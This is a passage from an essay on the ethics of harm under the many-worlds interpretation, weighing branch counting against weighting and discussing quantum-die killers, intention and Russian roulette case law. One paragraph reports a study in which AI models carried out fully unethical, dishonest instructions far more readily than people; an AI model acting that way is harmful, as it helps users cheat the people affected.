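Khawaja also discusses a local version that counts outcomes when each branching takes place and ignores later splits. This version keeps the stranger's risk at 1/2 however long QUMaD runs. But the agent can evade this rule by doing all the splitting in one step, with a network of beam splitters that sends half of a photon's weight to one detector and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 more. If the arm breaks only when the first detector clicks, this single measurement has 1,025 outcomes, only one of which is harmful.

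Khawaja doesn't worry much about the vagueness of branches, because the chances in statistical physics may be vague too and we still use them. If different ways of defining a branch give different ratios, a rational person could adopt a range of credences instead of a single number. This is a fair reply for a theory of belief, but it helps a harm rule less. If the ratios vary as widely as Wallace thinks, the range might stretch from almost 0 to almost 1, and almost no limit on harm would settle whether an act is permitted.

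A different kind of counting agrees with the Born rule. *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Saunders, 2022) begins with a fault in the old method. In the polarizing beam splitter described earlier, the photon can be adjusted so that none of its weight should reach the output that triggers the harm. If the angle is wrong by a billionth of a degree, the harmful branch has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²², but the old method still counts it as one branch out of two. No real setting is exact, so the old method gives the same answer at practically every angle.

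Saunders proposes dividing the quantum state into pieces of equal amplitude and counting them. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann similarly divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal size. In the broken-arm case, we can use pieces of weight 1/2,048. The harmless side contains 1,024 of them, one for each sub-branch. The harmful side also contains 1,024, because even a single large-scale outcome includes a vast number of microscopic variations. The share of harm is 1,024/2,048 = 1/2, and further measurements on either side don't change it. In general, the number of pieces is proportional to the weight.

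Saunders (2024), in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, develops this into a theory in which probabilities are proportions of microscopic states that all exist. Khawaja objects that the equal pieces aren't branches, because Saunders groups them by size instead of by whether they interfere. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) calls the rule a step in the right direction but insufficient, since branches generally occupy different proportions of the quantum state. Neither criticism brings the loophole back, because an agent who adopts Saunders's count assigns every harm the same probability as the weight-based rule does.

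*On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) describes a rival many-worlds scheme that has the same result. Its worlds are like threads that never divide, and a branch is a bundle of them. A measurement sorts the threads into smaller bundles, in proportions that agree with the Born rule. QUMaD would therefore sort existing worlds without creating new ones.

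### Betting on the diluted branch

We can test the diluting kinds of counting by replacing the broken arm with a bet. You bet $100 that a quantum bit will read 0 and go to sleep. If you win, a friend runs QUMaD for ten measurements before waking you. If you lose, the friend wakes you without running it. According to Khawaja's rule, you should be almost certain of waking up richer, since 1,024 of the 1,025 branches contain a winner. But quantum theory predicts that you will win about half the time, and its predictions have held up extremely well.

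Khawaja concludes that rational people in a branching world may have good reason to count branches, and that this is a serious problem for many-worlds because counting gives the wrong probabilities. The paper doesn't recommend the bet, and an agent can't use the rule to excuse a harm. If branch counts determine the stranger's risk, experiments are evidence against many-worlds, and so against the existence of the 1,024 harmless branches; if they don't, the risk is still 1/2.

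In *Decision-based Probabilities in the Everett Interpretation*, Price (2006) accepts that decoherence rules out treating all branches equally, though he thinks Wallace's argument would face difficulty if branches were sharply defined. In that case, somebody might use weights to predict experiments but counts to judge harm, because pain is just as bad in a small branch as in a large one. This is the most plausible form of branch counting, but it supports counting the injured people rather than calculating their share of all branches, since uninjured people in other branches do nothing to help those who are injured.

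Summing across branches prevents the dilution, but it makes the doctor's idle measurements a moral disaster. A utilitarian could also outweigh the injury by running QUMaD in the harmless branch until there are enough happy people, which a harm constraint would not allow.

### Weighting each branch

Carroll offers two ways out of the puzzle about QUMaD. We could decide that simple utilitarianism is wrong, since adding up well-being already leads to strange results in a single world. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" so good at feeling pleasure that everybody else ought to suffer for its sake. The solution that Carroll thinks fits many-worlds better is to weight well-being as the weight-based rule weights harm. After ten measurements, a world with well-being U has become 1,024 branches with a total of

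1,024 × (1/1,024) × U = U

so QUMaD has achieved nothing. Likewise, however often a branch of weight w containing harm h splits, the total harm stays at w × h. The broken arm counts as 1/2 in every row of the table, and we never need to know how many branches there are.

Carroll points out that physicists already have to treat energy this way. If we added up the full energy of every branch, each measurement would double the energy of the universe. Multiplying each branch's energy by its weight keeps the total constant. Carroll therefore prefers to describe branching as dividing the universe into thinner, almost identical slices rather than copying it.

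The comparison with energy shows that weighting branches is natural in physics, but it doesn't prove that suffering works the same way. Khawaja argues that nothing in quantum theory connects a branch's weight with the value of what happens there. That objection has some force against treating pain in a branch with tiny weight as a tiny amount of pain. It has much less force against the claim that ten spin measurements in another branch don't make breaking someone's arm more acceptable.

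## A new leg at the cost of a maimed copy: may low-weight harm be discounted?

The philosopher Huw Price (2008) objects to discounting pain by branch weight. To explain why, he imagines in *Decisions, Decisions* that he has lost his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital's Cloning Clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it in place of the missing one. He might lose the left leg too, or die under the anaesthetic, but if these risks are small, it seems rational to agree.

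On the way there he learns that it is really a *Body* Cloning Clinic. The surgeons will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body, cut off the copy's good right leg and give it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, complain, and receive the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk of ending up like this. Price is much less happy with this arrangement. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs doesn't help. He adds that it doesn't seem to help either if the other ward is in another branch of very low weight.

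Suppose the leg-cloning operation leaves the patient legless 1% of the time. The weight-based rule then gives these figures.

| Version | Who ends up legless | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leg cloned, one world | The patient, with a 1% chance | 0.01 |
| Leg cloned, many worlds | The patient in a branch of weight 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Body cloned, other ward down the corridor | The copy, in every branch | 1 |
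| Body cloned, other ward in a small branch | The copy, in a branch of weight 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weight-based rule matches Price's view of a copy down the corridor, but not of a legless man in a small branch. Price compares that man to the copy down the corridor, while under the rule, the harm to him counts like an unlikely accident.

Part of the discomfort may arise because the clinic steals one man's leg to mend another. Price also mentions the similar case of a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to save five patients. But nobody can move a leg between branches, and when an ordinary operation goes wrong in a low-weight branch, the patient's loss there doesn't help the patients in other branches. A closer parallel would be a clinic that copied the patient, operated on both and botched one operation. That still seems disturbing, though less so.

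### People who probably won't exist

If there is only one world, a patient who wakes up with two legs doesn't worry about the legless man he might have been, because there is no such man. Before the operation he couldn't be certain that there would be no such man, but he was very confident, and in practice being very confident that someone won't exist is close to believing it. Price calls this the Credence-Existence Link. On this account, we may give little thought to an unlikely victim only because there will probably be no victim.

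On the many-worlds interpretation, there will certainly be a maimed copy. His pain is real, and the low weight of his branch doesn't put his existence in doubt. Anyone who wants to give him 1% of the usual concern therefore needs another reason, and Price thinks nobody has found one.

But this account of a single world may be too simple. If a health service approves a million of these operations, it can be practically certain that about 10,000 real people will lose their remaining leg. Most of us would still allow the operations if the patients agreed, because each patient had good reason to take the risk. So we sometimes accept harm even when we know there will be victims. Price could reply that each of the million patients can hope to have no legless future, whereas a patient in a branching world can't. But it isn't obvious that losing this hope makes a 1% risk unacceptable.

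### Caring in proportion to weight

The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends discounting without appealing to uncertainty. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), she argues that people who are about to branch already know what will happen: each successor will see a different result. They need a way to balance their successors' interests, so she proposes a *caring measure*, the degree to which an agent cares about each branch, which for a rational agent should equal the branch's weight.

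Greaves's example is a form you may sign before somebody measures a particle's spin. If you sign, your spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. If you don't, neither will eat anything. Let olives be worth −1, hunger 0 and chocolate 1, and let w be the weight of the chocolate branch. Signing is then worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1

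so you should sign if w is more than 1/2. Someone who thinks it wrong to force-feed one successor for another's treat would refuse even at w = 0.999.

For Greaves, being real is all or nothing, so a successor in a low-weight branch is as real as any other. But there is *less of* that successor, and more of your future lies in a high-weight branch. Price can't see why our concern for a real person should depend on how much of them exists. A rule against deliberately hurting people still applies when the victims are few, so it is unclear why it should lapse when there is only a little of the victim.

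Greaves accepts caring by weight as something close to a basic principle, and compares it to self-interest. If a future self is only a later person with the right causal and mental connections to you, nobody can prove that you ought to care about that person, but it is still reasonable to care. Likewise, an agent could consistently ignore branch weights. Such agents would tend to die out in the high-weight branches, but they would not care about that. This seems a fair defence of what people may do with their own futures, but a weaker basis for telling a stranger that an injury in a low-weight branch hardly counts, since the stranger could consistently reject the principle.

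Price also reports that Greaves replied, at a conference in 2007, that sharing out goods among several people differs from choosing among branches, because in the branching case all the recipients are *me*. Price answers that in decision theory, all that matters is what the agent cares about at the time of choosing. If you were making a decision that would affect a group of children you cared about equally, and then learned that you would be reincarnated as one of them, you would have no reason to start assigning probabilities to which child you would be, because you already wanted all of them to be happy.

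When the act affects a stranger, none of the recipients is the agent. A defender of weights could still adapt Greaves's point, since the injured and uninjured people are all successors of the same stranger. That might justify a small risk in return for a benefit to the stranger, such as a new leg, but it doesn't justify a risk taken for somebody else's benefit.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

Deutsch and Wallace hope to show that rationality itself requires us to use branch weights. Their argument relies on symmetry, and Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, quotes Wallace's simplest version. An atom is in an even superposition of spin up and spin down. In Game 1 the agent gets a reward if the result is up, and in Game 2 if it is down. The states afterwards are

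Game 1: (1/√2) × (up, reward) + (1/√2) × (down, nothing)

Game 2: (1/√2) × (down, reward) + (1/√2) × (up, nothing)

The agent cares only about the reward and won't object if somebody erases the record of the spin. After the erasure, both games leave exactly the same state:

(1/√2) × (reward) + (1/√2) × (nothing)

The agent has no reason left to prefer one game over the other, so it should value them equally. This argument would fail in a single world, because only one result would happen, and anyone who knew which one would bet on it.

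When the weights are unequal, say 1/4 for a harmful branch and 3/4 for a harmless one, we can split the harmless branch into three branches of weight 1/4 each. By symmetry, all four branches should then matter equally. If splitting alone makes no difference, as Wallace's principle of branching indifference requires, the original harmless branch must matter three times as much as the harmful one.

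*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009) turns this sketch into a theorem. Besides branching indifference, the axioms require that an agent rank the available acts consistently and that the agent's plans agree with the later preferences of the agent's successors. Another axiom, state supervenience, requires a rational agent to value two acts equally if they produce the same physical state.

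Price tests the argument with an agent called Heretic. She agrees that the atom's state is even but makes decisions as if the weights were 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down. She prefers Game 2, even after the erasure, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win that way. Price concludes that the argument assumes that the actual weights matter, which it was meant to prove. But Heretic is an odd example to base an objection on, because both games leave the same people with the same rewards, and there is no hidden fact about which of them she will become. Her preference makes more sense in a single world, where the two games could lead to different results.

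Other critics challenge the axioms themselves. *Against the Principle of "State Supervenience"* argues that only someone who already uses probabilistic notions can defend state supervenience as a requirement of rationality. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), which follows an earlier check of the formal proof, finds the justifications for most of the axioms problematic and sometimes contradictory. It also suggests that the argument may be circular, because Wallace uses decoherence to identify the branches, and decoherence may depend on the Born rule.

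The physicist Adrian Kent makes a broader criticism in *One World versus Many* (2010). He describes toy models of many worlds in which branches have weights that play no part in rational choice, so the mere existence of a weight isn't a reason to care about it. He also doubts that an exact decision theory makes sense when the branches are fuzzy. He argues that even if they were sharp, some coherent ways of choosing would violate Wallace's axioms.

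### Agents who want variety, one success or equality

Some of these agents want things only a branching world can supply. A person might like one successor to become a pianist and another a doctor, or might want at least one successor to do well and not care about the rest. In *How to Prove the Born Rule*, Wallace (2010) considers several such counterexamples, including a Variety Rule, and identifies the premise each one violates.

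Both of these people can violate the requirement that plans agree with later preferences. If each successor would rather be a doctor after the branching, the original agent's plan to have one pianist goes against the wishes of everyone who will have to live with it. An agent who cares only about having one success sees no point in packing painkillers for an unlucky successor, who will certainly want them.

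Someone committed to variety can avoid the conflict. The pianist, for example, might go on practising unhappily to keep the branches varied. But then a successor's preferences depend on what happens in other branches, whereas Wallace's framework assumes that they depend only on what happens in the successor's own branch. Price's main objection is to this assumption. Many-worlds adds the whole collection of branches to the world, and a person may have preferences about that collection. Rationality governs how people pursue their preferences but usually not which preferences they have. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Price's view of the shark case, but it does show that his view requires caring about the collection as a whole.

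Equality is another such concern. If it is wrong to use a quantum coin to favour one version of a person over another, then even giving a friend a present on heads is wrong. *Inequality Penalty* calls such consequences potentially paralysing. Price gives a milder example, in which a parent leaves $1,100 to each of six children and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off than if each had received $1,000, but many parents would think the division unjust.

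An agent who valued *only* equality across branches would not protect strangers. If a quantum bit will cause a stranger's arm to be broken in half the branches, the agent could restore equality by breaking the arm in the other half too. So the agent also needs some concern for how well people do, and still has to decide how much a low-weight branch counts.

It may also matter who made the choice. In Preposterous Universe's *AMA* (2023), a listener asked Carroll whether the hundred future selves in the gamble differ from a hundred strangers, since all of them would remember deciding to take it. Carroll replied, in an answer that *Inequality Penalty* quotes, that this could matter in principle, though not much in this case. If other people are to receive the rewards, we should let them choose, since they know their own tolerance for risk. The legless copy at Bondi remembers signing the form,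 unlike a bystander in a small branch.

### Price's alternative rules

Price sketches some principles that might replace the weighted sum. One is that we shouldn't knowingly let any of our descendants (successors in future branches) fall below a baseline, at least not just to give others a modest advantage. Another treats good and bad luck differently. An Everettian might happily buy a lottery ticket, so that most descendants lose a trivial sum and one is certain to win the jackpot. Making one descendant miserable so that the rest do slightly better is much harder to accept.

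Price also mentions trading quantity of descendants for quality, as in quantum Russian roulette. Death has to count as falling below the baseline, because otherwise the clinic could comply by killing every patient whose operation failed.

A more radical proposal, Outcome Egalitarianism, gives every outcome of non-zero weight equal consideration. Unlike branch counting, it depends only on whether there is a branch in which the patient is legless, not on how many there are, so it doesn't matter that the number of branches is undefined. Price even counts this in its favour, asking why we shouldn't treat outcomes alike if none happens "more often" than another.

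It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. "Two legs" could be split into "two legs and rain" and "two legs and sunshine". If the outcomes had to share a fixed total of concern, this split would change how much went to "no legs". Price credits the philosopher Peter Lewis with avoiding the problem by giving each outcome a weight of 1, on the grounds that all of them are certain to happen. But if we then add up the values of the outcomes, mentioning the weather makes the two-legged patient count twice. Splitting the outcome is harmless only if we don't add the values and instead look, for example, at the worst outcome. That brings the proposal very close to the any-branch rule.

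### Whether the baseline forbids everything

The any-branch rule would forbid driving to work. Price notes in a footnote that any intention has a small chance of failing, so a decision to do something leaves some descendants who do it and some who don't. If so, even a firm decision to hurt nobody leaves some descendants who hurt somebody. Without exceptions, the rule would then forbid every option, including staying at home and doing nothing.

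Refusing to discount low-weight harm would also stop us from telling good options from bad ones. Suppose that a sober surgeon leaves the patient legless in branches of weight 0.01 and a drunk one does so in branches of weight 0.4. With either surgeon, the patient has two legs in some branches, has none in others and dies in others. An exceptionless baseline rules out both surgeons. They rank equally under Outcome Egalitarianism because they lead to the same list of outcomes, so neither view gives the patient a reason to choose the sober surgeon.

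Price's baseline rules out harm only when it is done for a *modest* advantage, so it would probably allow emergency surgery. It wouldn't allow driving out for ice cream. But people who stay at home also fall downstairs in some branches, so we would still need to know which choice was worse.

We might also ignore branches of extremely low weight. Price says that in a single world, our beliefs have a practical limit of resolution, and we treat probabilities below it as zero. An Everettian can't say that the people in tiny branches don't exist, but can say that many of them would be injured whatever we did. That seems a sensible reason to ignore them, but it relies on weight, as does any reason for preferring the sober surgeon. Once we admit that harm at weight 0.4 is worse than harm at weight 0.01, weight has some moral importance, and the dispute is about how much.

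One compromise would multiply any loss below the baseline by a factor k before weighting it. Suppose the operation leaves the patient legless in branches of total weight p, and that gaining a leg is as good as losing one is bad. The patient should agree if

(1 − p) > k × p, or p < 1/(k + 1)

With k = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and the patient accepts any failure rate below 50%. With k = 10 the limit is about 9%, and with k = 100 it is just under 1%, so the patient would narrowly refuse our operation. As k grows toward infinity, the rule approaches the any-branch rule. A moderate k gives special protection to the worst-off descendants without forbidding ordinary risks such as leaving the house.

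A cautious person in a single world could use the same formula, with p as a probability. To defend his different reactions at the two clinics, Price would have to choose a higher k for many-worlds than for one world, because in many-worlds the victim is certain to exist. His story somewhat supports a higher k, but the health service's 10,000 victims suggest that the increase should be small.

### Quantum coins and ordinary coins

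Under the weight-based rule, acting on a quantum coin is as permissible as acting on an ordinary fair coin, whether or not the person tossing it believes in other branches. Breaking a sleeping stranger's arm on the reading of a quantum bit is as wrong as breaking it on the toss of a penny, because each counts as half a broken arm.

Price's baseline can make quantum randomness worse than ordinary uncertainty. Consider two drugs that are equally good apart from their risks. Drug A kills anyone with a certain undetectable gene, which 1% of patients have. Drug B causes a fatal clot through quantum noise in branches of weight 0.01. A given patient either has the gene or doesn't, so Drug A has a 99% chance of killing none of that patient's descendants and a 1% chance of killing them all. Drug B is certain to kill some of them. The drugs are equally good under the weight-based rule, but A is better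 under Price's baseline because nobody who prescribes it *knows* that a descendant will die.

This preference might go too far. If the gene were present in 20% of patients, Drug A would still offer an 80% chance of keeping everyone above the baseline, and Drug B would still offer none. A strict follower of the baseline would therefore accept twenty times the overall risk of death to avoid a certain death in a small branch. Almost any patient would object, presumably including one who believed in many-worlds. With a moderate k the preference disappears, because the formula penalises the average loss and treats the two kinds of risk alike.

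The baseline gives no particular reason to avoid quantum devices either. If Albrecht and Phillips are right about nerve signals and coin tosses, a tossed penny already lands differently in different branches, and many accidents turn out differently too. If someone refuses to let a quantum bit endanger a stranger because one version of the stranger is certain to suffer, they should object to using a penny for the same reason.

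## Killing by quantum die: intention, blame and the law

None of the four rules for counting harm refers to the agent's intentions. Yet most people, and most courts, think it worse to break a stranger's arm on purpose than by accident. An agent who lets a quantum device determine whether somebody dies might therefore offer excuses that don't depend on how harm is counted: that they didn't intend the death, that the device made the choice, or that only some of their successors did the killing.

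### Two captors

In *The Case for Quantum Morality*, a post on an MIT blog, Daniel G. (2017) imagines that a killer has trapped you in a room and holds two dice. If both show six, he will let you go. Otherwise he will kill you. Both show six, but he complains and rolls again. He gets double sixes a thousand more times, then gives up and leaves. With ordinary dice the story is absurd. But if many-worlds is true and the dice are quantum, so that each number from 1 to 6 comes up in branches of equal weight, the story happens in some branch, and you are dead in almost all the others. Daniel G. asks whether we should punish the killer for attempted murder or for all the murders he committed in other worlds.

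Daniel G. then reverses the case, since the survivor's branch is so rare that worrying about it may seem pointless. The captor now rolls the two dice a thousand times and kills you only if every roll is a double six. He kills you in one branch of tiny weight and leaves you unhurt in the rest. You are far more likely to kill a pedestrian on your morning drive than to find yourself in that branch, and we don't punish people for driving to work. Daniel G. suggests that the captor's punishment should perhaps be proportional to the number of worlds in which he kills.

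The one-roll captor rolls once and kills you unless he gets a double six. The thousand-roll captor kills you only if he gets a double six on all thousand rolls, so his fatal branch has a weight of (1/36)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶.

| Rule | One-roll captor | Thousand-roll captor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based | 35/36 ≈ 0.97 of a death | About 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶ of a death |
| Branch-counting | 35 harmful branches out of 36, or 1 out of 2 | 1 harmful branch out of about 10¹⁵⁵⁶, or 1 out of 1,001 |
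| Survival-conditioned, if the victim must survive | 0 | 0 |
| Survival-conditioned, if any survivor will do | 0.97 of a death | About 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶ of a death |
| Any-branch | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the branch-counting row, the second figure for each captor is based on classing each roll only as a double six or not. The figure of 1,001 also assumes that the captor stops at the first roll that isn't a double six.

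### Intending a death on a condition

The one-roll captor had a conditional intention to kill you, meaning a settled plan to do it if a certain condition held. He may say that he didn't intend to kill you, since he was ready to let you go, but a robber who demands your money or your life has the same kind of intention. The robber would rather have the money, yet he intends to kill you if you refuse. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who is ready to kill any driver who resists can have the intent that the federal carjacking law requires, even if every driver hands over the keys.

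Many-worlds weakens the captor's excuse because he knows beforehand that he will kill you in branches with 35/36 of the weight, whereas in a single world you might survive the dice roll and he would kill nobody. Under many-worlds, he is like a host who poisons 35 of 36 cups, knowing that guests will drink them all.

The captor who will kill you only if he rolls a thousand double sixes is a harder case. In a single world, it is doubtful that he intends to kill you, because people don't normally intend what they regard as practically impossible. His threat is almost a promise not to kill you. On many-worlds, he can be sure that the killing will happen somewhere, so it makes more sense to say that he intends it. This doesn't make you any less safe. The branches in which he loses patience and shoots you without waiting for the dice surely have far more weight than the one in which he rolls a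 thousand double sixes.

Intention is also relevant to Daniel G.'s comparison to driving. A drive to work kills a pedestrian in branches of much greater weight than the branch with a thousand double sixes, so the weight-based rule on its own ranks the drive as the more harmful act. Anyone who thinks the dice-rolling is worse has to appeal to something besides the risk of death. They could appeal to the captor's intention, since his plan has worked in the branch with a thousand double sixes, whereas the driver's plan has gone wrong when a pedestrian dies. They could also appeal to the fact that the captor locks you in a room and threatens you in every branch.

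The doctrine of double effect builds on this difference between aiming at harm and merely foreseeing it. It permits an act with a harmful effect if four conditions hold: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent doesn't want the harm for its own sake, the agent doesn't use the harm as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people next door, while another aims to kill the same people in order to terrify the survivors.

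The doctrine already covers side effects that are certain, so many-worlds doesn't turn ordinary risk-taking into intentional killing. A surgeon may know that an operation will kill the patient in a branch of weight 0.01, but she doesn't aim at the death in any branch, and in the fatal one she will be trying to prevent it.

A captor could try to use the doctrine too. Suppose he doesn't care whether you die and only enjoys gambling for high stakes. He wires the dice to a gun so that he has nothing to do after the roll, and he calls your possible death a side effect of his entertainment. He may be right, since his excitement seems to depend on the danger rather than the death. But entertainment can't justify a 35/36 risk of killing someone. If the gun fires only after a thousand double sixes, the risk is so small that almost any innocent purpose would outweigh it. The doctrine would then excuse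 a gambler who was indifferent to your death, provided he hadn't locked you up, but would still condemn one who hoped for it.

### Devices that kill and devices that give instructions

A captor who rolls dice to decide on a killing has already decided which numbers will mean death. The dice have no aims and only produce numbers, so if he says that they made the choice, he overlooks his own part in it.

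The device determines how much he still has to do. An automatic device, such as the gun wired to the dice, kills without further help. An instructing device only displays a result, which somebody must then obey or refuse. Daniel G.'s captor has an instructing device, because the dice can't hurt anyone until he acts on the result.

An agent who uses an automatic device does nothing more after starting it. We therefore have to judge the whole act at that moment, by the harm the device will cause across the branches and by the agent's reasons for starting it. The agent is responsible for the result in the same way as a person who sets a trap.

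With an instructing device, the agent faces another decision after reading the result, and the low weight of the branch no longer helps to justify the killing. Suppose the thousand-roll captor rolls a double six all thousand times. Before he started, the expected harm was 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶ of a death. Now he is in the branch where the result is an instruction to kill, and if he shoots, you will die in nearly all the branches that follow. The constraint against killing forbids the shot just as it would if he had not used dice. He may reply that he had resolved to obey them, but resolving to do something wrong gives him no reason to do it.

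A limit on risk might therefore permit somebody to consult an instructing device without permitting them to obey it. Consulting it isn't innocent either if the person means to obey, because this puts the victim in danger. If the one-roll captor goes through with the killing in a share q of the branches, by weight, where the dice tell him to, your risk of death is

(35/36) × q

With q = 0.9, this is about 0.875, compared with 0.972 for the wired gun. The device is safer only to the extent that he might relent.

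In Daniel G.'s story, the captor's own rule requires him to release you after the first double six, but he rolls again instead. Someone who follows a random device only when it gives the result they want has made the choice themselves.

The possibility of refusal also matters when an agent delegates the last step, because automating that step removes a person who might have said no. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. People also cheated more when they delegated to a machine, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, and over 80% cheated when they could simply set the machine a goal. However,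 cheating is very different from killing, and the language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

### Successors who did not kill

Suppose the one-roll captor gets a double six and lets you go. He may argue that his counterparts in other branches killed you but he didn't. In *Many worlds, many selves*, the philosopher Emily Qureshi-Hurst says we can hold somebody responsible for an act only if they are the same person who performed it and they performed it freely. If your identical twin pushed your grandmother over, it would be deeply wrong to punish you because you look like the culprit. Qureshi-Hurst thinks it unclear whether our counterparts in other branches are us or only people who resemble us.

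But an innocent twin had no part in the push, whereas the captor shares a past with the killers, in which he trapped you, decided which numbers meant death and rolled the dice. If the gun was wired to the dice, that past contains the entire crime, so all the successors are equally responsible for the deaths. If the gun had to be fired by hand, the killers did something that the captor didn't do, so he is responsible for the plan and the danger but not for the shots.

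A more radical version of the excuse draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments about a person who divides into two. The two successors can't both be identical with the original, because they aren't identical with each other. According to Qureshi-Hurst, some philosophers conclude that dividing is a kind of death. On that view, no captor in any branch is the man who rolled the dice. Many-worlds is also deterministic, and many philosophers think determinism is incompatible with acting freely. But both arguments would excuse everybody for everything. Branching happens all the time, and a murderer who uses a knife is subject to the same physical laws, so rolling dice gives the captor no special excuse.

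We can now return to Daniel G.'s question about punishment. Let M be the full sentence for murder and w the weight of the branches in which you die. Courts that sentence only the captors who kill impose a total punishment, weighted by branch, of wM. They could reach the same total by giving every captor a sentence of wM whatever happened. But if they give the killers M and also give the other captors wM for the deaths elsewhere, the total is

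wM + (1 − w)wM = wM(2 − w)

For small w this is nearly twice as much. Giving every captor wM avoids the double counting but also has an absurd result. In the branch where the thousand-roll captor has killed you, a judge with the body and a full confession would give him almost no sentence.

Daniel G. wonders whether even the possibility that many-worlds is true should make the captor's punishment harsher. He calls the interpretation perhaps the dominant view among scientists, but the polls described earlier contradict this. A court that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt could hardly convict anyone of murders in branches that most physicists don't believe in. But it can punish the one-roll captor for exposing you to a 35/36 risk of death, which he did on any interpretation.

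Daniel G. also compares people in other branches to animals. A biological barrier separates us from animals and a causal one separates us from other branches, but neither obviously makes suffering unimportant. The comparison supports caring about victims in other branches, but it gives courts no reason to try the same crime twice, since nothing a court does in one branch can help or protect anyone in another.

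### Gambling with a life in court

Real defendants have argued that a death was left to chance. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 17-year-old James Malone had put one cartridge in a five-chamber revolver and proposed "Russian poker" to a 13-year-old friend, William Long. Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead". Malone held the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone testified that he hadn't expected the gun to go off and had no wish to hurt Long.

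The jury believed that Malone had not intended to kill but convicted him of second-degree murder, and the court upheld a sentence of five to ten years. It reasoned that three pulls on five chambers made the consequences "at least sixty per cent certain", and that disregarding such a danger was malice. The court also distinguished accidental means from accidental results. If Malone had carelessly knocked Long off a stool, both the act and the death would have been accidents. But he pulled the trigger deliberately, so only the result was accidental, and that did not excuse him.

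The court could call this murder because malice does not require an intention to kill. *Homicide*, a chapter in a 2023 law textbook from Open Casebook, reprints Pennsylvania's definition of murder as unlawful killing with malice aforethought, "express or implied". Pennsylvania now classes killings like this one as third-degree murder. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have drawn on, classes a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

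The victim had better odds in a Massachusetts case. In 1994, Justin Ward loaded two bullets into a five-chamber gun, spun the cylinder, pointed the gun at Erika Epperson and pulled the trigger once. She died several days later. In *Commonwealth v. Ward*, Justice Fried (1997) reduced the conviction from first-degree to second-degree murder because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider Ward's mental impairment in deciding premeditation. But the court refused to reduce it further to manslaughter, because Ward "chose to gamble with the life of another" and the jury could have found malice from his actions alone.

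Fried also cites decisions from Louisiana and Michigan. The Louisiana court found a specific intent to kill or badly injure in a man who loaded one bullet, tried the gun on himself and then shot somebody else. In the Michigan case, a man loaded four bullets and positioned the cylinder to keep the gun from firing, but he was mistaken about which way it turned. The court held that a jury could infer an intent to kill.

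These cases also involved both kinds of uncertainty. The court in *Malone* doesn't describe Malone spinning the cylinder, so the cartridge's position may have been a fixed but unknown fact when he first pulled the trigger. Ward did spin the cylinder, and if the estimates of Albrecht and Phillips for a tossed coin apply to a cylinder spun by hand, his gun fired in some branches and not in others. Both courts called the killing second-degree murder, and neither had reason to ask about the physics.

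The one-roll captor who shoots by hand intends to kill when he pulls the trigger, so the dice make no difference to the charge. If he wired the gun to the dice, a prosecutor who couldn't prove intent could still rely on *Malone*, because a 35/36 risk of death is far higher than the three-in-five risk in that case. The thousand-roll captor's risk is too small to count as reckless. But if he hoped to kill you and his wired gun went off, the killing would be intentional despite the poor odds, as it would be if a sniper took a nearly impossible shot at an enemy and hit.

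The legal results differ more if nobody dies. Attempted murder generally requires an intent to kill, so a person in Malone's position whose gun didn't fire would usually face a lesser charge, such as reckless endangerment. Agreeing to a lethal lottery raises separate questions about consent, though Long's "go ahead" didn't prevent Malone's conviction.

### Whether people blame the die

Outside court, leaving a decision to chance may work better as an excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. In each group of four, player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players. In some versions, A could let B decide. In another, with 132 participants, A could leave the decision to a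 computerized die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division.

| What happened | Average points taken from A |
|---|---|
| A chose the unfair division (die version) | 4.64 |
| A used the die and it chose unfairly | 2.98 |
| A used the die and it chose fairly | 0.56 |
| A chose the fair division (die version) | 0.18 |
| A let B decide and B chose unfairly | 1.31 |

Player A therefore escaped about 36% of the punishment by using the die, and much more by handing the decision to a person. The receivers took an average of 3.96 points from B when B made the unfair choice, but had nobody comparable to punish when the unfair outcome came from the die.

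The 36% reduction doesn't prove that the receivers blamed the die, because an A who used it created only a 40% chance of an unfair division. Averaged over both results, the punishment for using the die was

0.4 × 2.98 + 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 1.53 points

If the receivers had punished A in proportion to the risk, the average would have been 0.4 × 4.64 ≈ 1.86 points. Compared with that, using the die reduced the punishment by only about 18%. But whom the receivers punished depended heavily on luck. They took five times as much from A when the die landed on the unfair option as when it landed on the fair one, although A had done the same thing in both cases.

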